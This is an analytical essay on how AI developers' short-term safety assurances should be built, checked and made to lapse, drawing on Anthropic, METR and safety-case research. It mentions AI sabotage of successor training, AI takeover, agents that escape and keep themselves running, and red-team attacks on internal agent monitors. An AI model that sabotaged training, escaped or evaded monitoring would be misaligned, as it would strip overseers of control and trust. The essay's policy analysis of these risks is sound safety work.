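Anthropic responded in February 2026 by dropping its pledge to pause, a change Karnofsky had argued for. He doesn't believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, and he expects competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity. GovAI accepts that competition makes the problem real, but points out that a pause would also have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted governments to act. If a company reports high risk but carries on, its report is unlikely to have the same effect.

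This change weakens the if-then defence of short assurances. Removing the penalty makes it easier for a company to admit that a model is dangerous, but it also removes the promise that something would then stop the next step. Anthropic has since clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should. OpenAI kept a similar option open in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where it wrote that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. Neither statement specifies what evidence would be enough to prompt a pause or a change of plans.

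The time available may also be short if METR's November findings are right, though Mowshowitz stresses that companies or governments could still choose to stop.

### Are the failures recoverable?

Every AI failure so far has been recoverable, but the systems involved were probably unable to cause a permanent disaster. Whether the next failure will be recoverable depends on the threat.

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, or tighten the filters, but it can't recall a stolen copy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also treats some sabotage as irreversible, such as an AI system secretly corrupting the training of its successors. A developer would discover such damage only after building several more steps on top of it, if at all.

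Resilience can make other failures less severe. In its policy proposals for the US government, Anthropic (2026) calls for investment that would make a biological or cyber attack harder to carry out and easier to recover from, whichever AI model the attacker used. This proposal supports Narayanan and Kapoor's approach when the risk is misuse. But such investment would do much less against an AI takeover, and slow public adoption would not prevent an AI company from quickly automating its own research. Step-by-step assurance is therefore easier to defend for a chatbot's public release than for research carried out by thousands of AI agents inside a company.

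### Marginal and industry-wide risk

People who agree about a model's dangers can still disagree about which risk its developer should assess. Marginal risk is what a developer's systems add to the risk that other companies' systems pose anyway. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report contrasts this with "absolute" risk, the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The industry's actual risk may differ, since competitors may be more careless or have weaker models.

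Suppose there are ten developers and two hypothetical dangers. In the first, each developer's AI has an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe by itself. In the second, terrorists have a 10% chance per year of causing a catastrophe if they can use at least one of the ten developers' models, and no chance otherwise.

| | AI acts by itself | Terrorists use any model |
| --- | --- | --- |
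| Total risk with ten developers | 9.56% | 10% |
| Total risk if one developer stops | 8.65% | 10% |
| Marginal risk of each developer | 0.91 points | 0 |
| Total risk if all ten stop | 0% | 0% |

In the second case, all ten developers can truthfully report that they add no risk, so their marginal risks sum to zero, yet together they create a 10% risk. Anthropic's absolute measure avoids this undercount because it is based on what would happen if everyone behaved the same way.

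Like comparisons between successive models, a marginal standard can also let risk build up over time if it allows each new model to be slightly more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available.

Marginal risk still matters for a single company's decision. If one developer stops in the second case, it gives up its income and influence without making anyone safer. Anthropic also argues that stopping alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would then set the pace. That argument assumes that competitors would behave much the same either way. But as Mowshowitz recounts, the August Risk Report lists several ways Anthropic speeds up AI elsewhere. Other developers train on its models' outputs, use Claude in their own work, pick up its research and attract investment by pointing to what it has shown is possible. Treating competitors' progress as fixed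 ignores these effects and understates the marginal risk.

Anthropic's policy requires the company to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its own marginal contribution to that risk is small. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and continues partly because of its competitors, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument that it adds little risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the report. These rules make the argument visible and harder to use casually, but they don't limit how large the total risk may become.

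### Do published roadmaps supply the missing plan?

A middle position is to accept a one-step assurance only if the developer also has a credible plan for later steps. For the plan to be credible, its measures must be enough to control the coming dangers, its deadlines must fall before those dangers arrive, and there must be some reason to expect the developer to follow it.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is a public attempt at one. It sets dated goals, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* keeps an archive of those it has completed, changed or abandoned. On October 19, 2026, the main ones stood as follows:

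| Goal | Deadline | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find ways around its biological safeguards better than outside participants can | January 1, 2027 | Completed early |
| Build prototypes for extreme security | September 30, 2026, moved from May 15 for one of the two | Broadly achieved, but without matching physical security |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | October 1, 2026 | Retired without a replacement |
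| Log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats | January 1, 2027 | Unfinished |
| Automate investigations of attacks | January 1, 2027 | Unfinished |
| Strengthen security across the company | July 1, 2027 | Unfinished |

Anthropic's automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons and took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. Anthropic did less well on its alignment goal. It kept its constitution public and tested its models against it, but challenged its own safety arguments less extensively than it had intended. It stopped routine checks of training data because they had found nothing that other reviews missed. It has promised to publish more of its thinking about alignment goals, but its roadmap still has no dated goal for the problem that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most.

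The deadlines are also late. In its roadmap, Anthropic called it plausible that AI would dramatically accelerate research "as soon as early 2027", and it expected to have achieved most of the roadmap's goals by then. But in November 2026 it announced that it had already met its threshold for such acceleration, when the logging goal was not due until January and the broad security goal was not due until July. That announcement concerned expected future models, so some of the work may still be finished before the most dangerous ones exist.

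Achieving every goal on the roadmap might still not be enough. Karnofsky separated what Anthropic could achieve from what would keep risk low because he thinks people work better towards a target they can reach. He compares this to a runner trying to beat a personal record instead of the world record. This is a good way to get work done, but success on the roadmap is not evidence that later models will be safe. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to protect models from the best-resourced state attackers within about two years except by pausing development or restricting it so much that the effect would be similar. Mowshowitz adds that the measures planned for automated research would not address concentration of power or loss of control.

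Anthropic's policy describes the measures the whole industry would need to take to keep risk low, including security against state attackers, but Anthropic won't commit to taking all of them alone. It promises to delay development as needed to make a strong safety argument if it both has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether such conditions apply.

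The roadmap's goals are not firm commitments either, because Anthropic chooses them, changes them and judges whether it has met them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concludes that the company has almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, since it also decides what counts as a good safety argument. GovAI is more positive about the roadmap because outsiders can at least see whether the work is progressing, but suggests that Anthropic could also have promised minimum staffing or spending for each goal.

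The roadmap covers only a short period. In October, its last deadline was just over eight months away, little longer than the three to six months between Risk Reports. The policy specifies safeguards only for the next level of capability, whereas the earlier version covered two levels. One goal, a proposal for how governments could control the pace of AI development, does concern later steps. It is due on January 15, 2027, and Anthropic has promised to publish either the proposal or its reasons for deciding against one.

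## What should a time-limited assurance contain, and when should it lapse?

A developer that vouches for only one step at a time needs to state where the step ends, what would end it sooner, and who is checking. Engineers in other dangerous industries have long written safety cases, documents that cover much of this. AI researchers began adapting them in 2024.

### From test results to an argument

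A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it should contain a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. A table of test scores supplies only the evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

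In *Safety Cases*, Joshua Clymer and three colleagues define the claim for AI as an acceptable limit, such as 0.1%, on the probability that a developer's systems cause a catastrophe during a "deployment window." This short-horizon assurance expires when the window closes, and a developer that wants to keep the systems running needs a new assessment.

Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument for such a claim. Developers can argue from inability, that the AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, or from control, that it could not do so given the measures around it. They can also argue from trustworthiness, that the AI reliably behaves as intended even though it could do great harm. The fourth kind is deference to AI advisers that have already proved trustworthy, which may be necessary once systems become too complex for people to assess. Clymer and colleagues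 expected developers to use the arguments in that order. Since 2023, developers have moved from "our model cannot do this" to "our safeguards will prevent it", which fits the first step of that prediction.

An inability argument depends on a chain of claims:

1. A red team, whose job is to look for ways to cause harm, has listed the strategies that users or the AI itself might try.
2. It has designed proxy tasks that the AI would have to master to carry out those strategies.
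3. The AI fails the tasks, even after further training on them.
4. That training reliably brings out the abilities the tasks require.
5. The red team is nearly as good at finding dangerous strategies as the people and AI systems that might use them.
6. The AI will remain unable to do the tasks throughout the deployment window, even if it learns or people modify it.

An inability argument needs an end date because of the sixth claim. People keep finding better tools for finished models, so a developer has to argue that the resulting gains will be small, or monitor them and reassess.

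*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out the argument for cyberattacks. It starts with the easiest ways to do harm, because an AI that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. In one example, an AI makes somebody without technical skills as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer chooses hacking exercises that need the same skills and tests whether the AI brings anyone up to the apprentice's level. The template also lists "defeaters", specific reasons the evidence might not support a claim. For example, if the exercises don't resemble real attacks, an AI's failure at them proves little.

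### Keeping the case open

No developer can test for attacks that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues therefore ask for evidence that the developer is monitoring for new kinds of attack, would respond to them effectively, and has a written procedure for revising the safety case. *Safety Cases* recommends that auditors keep checking the case and revoke its certification if new evidence invalidates the case. A safety case that people reopen when monitored facts change is called a dynamic safety case.

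Feakins and colleagues reply that safety cases were always supposed to be dynamic, and that most AI safety cases start too late. In other industries, the case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system is retired. AI researchers mostly write theirs for a finished model that is about to be released. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout development, rather than because the planes survived testing. An AI developer could likewise record how it changed training to limit a model's knowledge of weapons.

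The proposed timing is right, because a model can do harm inside a company before anyone decides to release it. The comparison with aircraft is less convincing. Engineers can calculate how a stronger part will affect an engine, but AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model. Safety arguments for AI will probably have to rely more on tests than those in aviation do.

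A safety case can also become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worries that safety cases harm developers' thinking, and would rather developers focused on collecting evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues similarly that companies' current claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify. Cotra also argues that it is hard to set a confident limit on the risk even over a few months, because AI research might suddenly accelerate, and would prefer outside investigators to study the open questions and publish what they find.

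If Cotra is right, a developer could follow every rule for a good assurance and still be badly wrong. But a precise assurance makes it easier for others to find the mistake.

### Ten things to include

Each item in this list would have prevented a problem that has already occurred with AI assurances, or made it visible sooner.

| What to include | Why |
| --- | --- |
| Threat models included and excluded | METR covered sabotage inside AI companies in August 2025 but not in November |
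| Models covered, including internal ones | Anthropic's February 2026 report left out Claude Mythos Preview |
| Start and end dates | An assurance that covers only "modest" improvements ends when people most need it |
| A numerical range for the risk | Readers can't tell whether "low" means 0.1% or 1% per quarter |
| Safety margin | METR did not say what task time horizon would be enough for catastrophe |
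| Load-bearing claims | Anthropic's rating depended on weapons filters that did not cover its contractors |
| Lapse conditions | "If trends hold" protects people only if somebody is checking the trends |
| Evidence withheld | Readers of Anthropic's August report couldn't tell how close its research was to doubling its pace |
| A score for the previous assurance | Anthropic later found that one of its February ratings had been too favourable |
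| A running total of accepted risk | Many small risks can add up to a large one |

In its June 2026 policy framework for the US government, Anthropic proposes that every large developer report on the same four threats: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research. With a common list, readers would notice if a developer left out a threat. The reports would cover every model a developer offers to outsiders and any "substantially riskier" model it uses internally. That wording leaves the developer to judge which internal models count. A safer rule would include every internal model that is more capable than the best public one.

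Readers also need to know when evaluators collected the evidence. METR printed the dates of its four-company study, February 16 to March 16, 2026, at the top of the report, which came out two months later. An assurance period should therefore start at the last test, not at publication, and end when the evidence expires under the assurance-period formula. Anthropic's framework starts with a report every six months but allows for more frequent ones if progress accelerates. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic is a good reason to shorten the interval.

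### Can anyone put a number on the risk?

Goemans and colleagues avoid a numerical limit on risk. They argue that comparing test scores with such a limit would suggest a precision that nobody can yet achieve, and that a verbal standard is more honest even though people will interpret it differently.

This is a good objection to a developer that claims to have calculated a risk of 0.1% from test results, but a weaker one to a developer that gives a range and describes it as its staff's judgement. A range from 0.01% to 1% would show readers how uncertain the staff are, which the word "low" does not. Without numbers, nobody can compare one assurance with the next or tell whether a series of them stays within a risk budget. *Safety Cases* adds that the acceptable probability should be lower for worse outcomes, so a developer should give separate ranges for, say, an attack that kills a thousand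 people and one that threatens humanity.

The running total must sum risks across threats as well as over time. A developer might find the risks from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control each acceptable, even though their sum is not. Goemans and colleagues include a claim that the total is acceptable, but they leave the proof outside their template and expect developers to rely on third parties, including governments, to judge the total.

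### When should an assurance lapse?

An assurance should lapse on its end date, or earlier if any claim it depends on fails. After that, people should stop relying on the old argument until somebody makes a new one, though a lapse doesn't mean that the models are dangerous.

A useful lapse condition refers to something people can observe, and the developer has to set it before knowing the result. "If any model scores above 70% on this test" is better than "if our models become much more capable", which leaves too much room for argument. Some conditions should concern safeguards. Anthropic's framework would require a new public assessment if a developer released a model that was materially more capable than its earlier ones in a dangerous area, or one with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability.

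Somebody also has to test the claims an assurance depends on while it is in force. METR's *Updates* describe how one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic earlier in 2026. An assurance that relies on monitoring could lapse automatically if a test like this finds a serious weakness and the company doesn't fix it within a set time.

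The developer then has to tell people quickly. Anthropic proposes that companies report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days of discovering them. If task time horizons double every two months, they grow by almost a fifth in those 15 days.

A lapse helps only if the developer can still restrict or withdraw the model. Goemans and colleagues note that nobody can effectively take an openly published model offline, because people can copy and redistribute it. A three-month assurance is therefore a poor basis for publishing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. The developer would need an argument that holds for as long as people might use the copies.

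### Who checks, and on what terms?

A developer has an interest in deciding that its own assurance still holds. METR proposes three investigations that outsiders could carry out inside a company. The first would examine misbehaviour by the company's AI systems and whether training may have hidden signs of something worse. The second would assess whether internal AI agents could get away with serious harm, and the third would measure how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR wants to assess each company as a whole, at regular intervals, and combine the results into an assessment of the industry. Regular assessments suit lapse conditions better than tests of each new model, because a safeguard can fail at any time.

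METR's terms with companies have improved, though each arrangement has had weaknesses:

| Exercise | Could the company block publication? | What readers learn about missing evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Yes, OpenAI had to approve the text | METR disclosed the approval and said that it had changed no conclusions |
| Study of four companies, February to March 2026 | No, but a company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information | METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions |
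| Pace of research at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | No, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information | METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on it |

The companies' right to withdraw silently is a serious flaw. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left because it disliked METR's findings. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the study to provide robust accountability. To protect its relationships with the companies, it challenged only the more important redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. One reader commented that the evaluator depends on this relationship more than the company does.

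In October 2026, Anthropic began to give METR staff access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace, but that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it aims to close the gap between what the company and evaluators know about its systems.

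An evaluator that takes no payment from a company may still hesitate to criticise it if it depends on the company for access. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need the companies' money, but it still needs their permission. Anthropic's framework would reduce this dependence by making outside evaluation compulsory. Evaluators would publish their own view of each risk and say whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

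### Does disclosure help competitors?

Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment of its research pace to protect information useful to competitors. This reason is partly about safety, because publishing a better training method could let other developers build dangerous models sooner.

Cotra replies that competitors need to learn from each other about safety. Companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private, so researchers read other companies' public reports to learn how those companies train and monitor their models. These reports usually contain too little detail to copy. Publication also lets outside scientists, who gain less from fast progress, help set standards, and shows which evaluators do careful work.

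The two arguments mostly concern different information. A description of how a company monitors its AI agents would help competitors make their own agents safer, while details of a training method would help them build more capable ones. Some evidence does both, such as measurements of how much AI speeds up research. But most of the ten items reveal no technical secrets. A company can publish an assurance's end date, the threats it leaves out and a score for the previous assurance without helping anyone train a model.

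The amount of redaction varies greatly. Anthropic made five redactions in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR judged that publishing the missing passages would have done the company some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. Anthropic redacted far more from the assessment of its research pace. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

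Anthropic's framework sets a good test, which is that a reader of the public version should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a conclusion about the level of risk similar to that of someone who has seen everything. Anthropic's August report meets this test for the level of risk from automated research, but Anthropic withheld how close it was to its warning threshold. The test should therefore also cover how close a developer is to a lapse condition.

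If a developer can't publish some evidence, an outside evaluator can examine it and report whether the conclusion depends on it. But the evaluator then becomes another target for thieves. METR (2026) uses six levels of confidentiality and restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. Attackers still stole a METR access key for public models in 2026 and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

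### What happens when an assurance expires?

Existing rules contain parts of this standard. Under California's SB 53, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks for updated reports on the most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and for estimates of when a developer will reach higher levels of risk. It also asks for safety margins and for the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's justification would no longer hold. New York's RAISE Act focuses on published safety policies and fast reporting of incidents. None of the three requires a running total of accepted risk.

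The nuclear industry has a stronger rule about expiry. Many countries require a full safety review of each plant about every ten years. The operator has to compare the plant with current standards as well as those in force when it was built, examine how it has aged, and show that it can run safely until the next review. If the plant falls short, the operator usually has to make improvements by a set date, and the regulator can restrict the plant or keep it shut until the work is done. Ten years would be far too long for AI, but the principle that an operator must pass a review to continue is useful.

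When an AI assurance expires, the developer can usually continue without a new one. Anthropic's framework includes options for changing this. A government agency could act if a developer failed to publish a required report, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time and access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, forbid it to deploy new models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. None of these remedies would stop a developer from training a more capable model, which may be the most dangerous step if the threat is automated research.

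### Rewriting a vague assurance

Suppose the company that makes the fictional Larch models announces, "Our next model will not be dangerous." Readers can't tell which dangers the company means, how sure it is, or when the promise ends. All names, dates and figures in the version below are invented.

| Part | What the company publishes |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | From 4 January to 30 March 2027, we put the chance that our models cause a catastrophe through the threats below at 0.01% to 0.1%. This is our staff's judgement, not a measurement |
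| Threats included | Runaway automation of our research; AI agents that escape and keep themselves running |
| Threats excluded | Biological weapons, cyberattacks by users, sabotage inside our company |
| Models | Larch 3, Larch 4 and an unreleased model still in training |
| Safety margin | Larch 4 has a task time horizon of 30 hours, with a range from 15 to 60. We think either threat would require at least 240 |
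| Load-bearing claims | Time horizons double no faster than every 2.5 months; a person reviews every change to our training code; nobody has stolen our models |
| Lapse conditions | Any of our models exceeds 120 hours; AI agents change training code without review; somebody steals a model |
| If it lapses | We will announce it within three days and give no more staff access to our newest model until we have completed a new assessment |
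| Evidence withheld | The computing power used for the model in training. Our outside evaluator has seen the figure and reports that the conclusion doesn't depend on it |
| Previous assurance | We forecast a time horizon below 40 hours, which was correct. We also missed a nine-day gap in code review, so we have raised our upper estimate of that period's risk from 0.05% to 0.1% |
| Running total | The upper estimates for our four assurances so far are 0.05%, 0.05%, 0.1% and 0.1%. They add up to 0.3%, and our limit is 1% |

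The end date follows from the other figures. Starting from 60 hours, the top of the range, the time horizon would take two doublings, or five months, to reach 240 hours. The model in training is about a month and a half ahead of Larch 4, so the evidence covers only three and a half months. That period runs from 15 December, when the company finished its tests, to 30 March. Almost three weeks of it had passed when the assurance began.

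The running total shows how soon the company will reach its risk limit, which the claim alone would not. At 0.1% per assurance, the company will reach it after seven more. If each lasts three months, the company has less than two years to make its models safer, slow down or explain why it should accept more risk.

Suppose the model in training reaches 130 hours on 20 February. The assurance lapses that day, even though nobody has come to harm and the model is still far below 240 hours. The company has until 23 February to announce the lapse, and it cannot give any more staff access to the model until the new assessment is complete.
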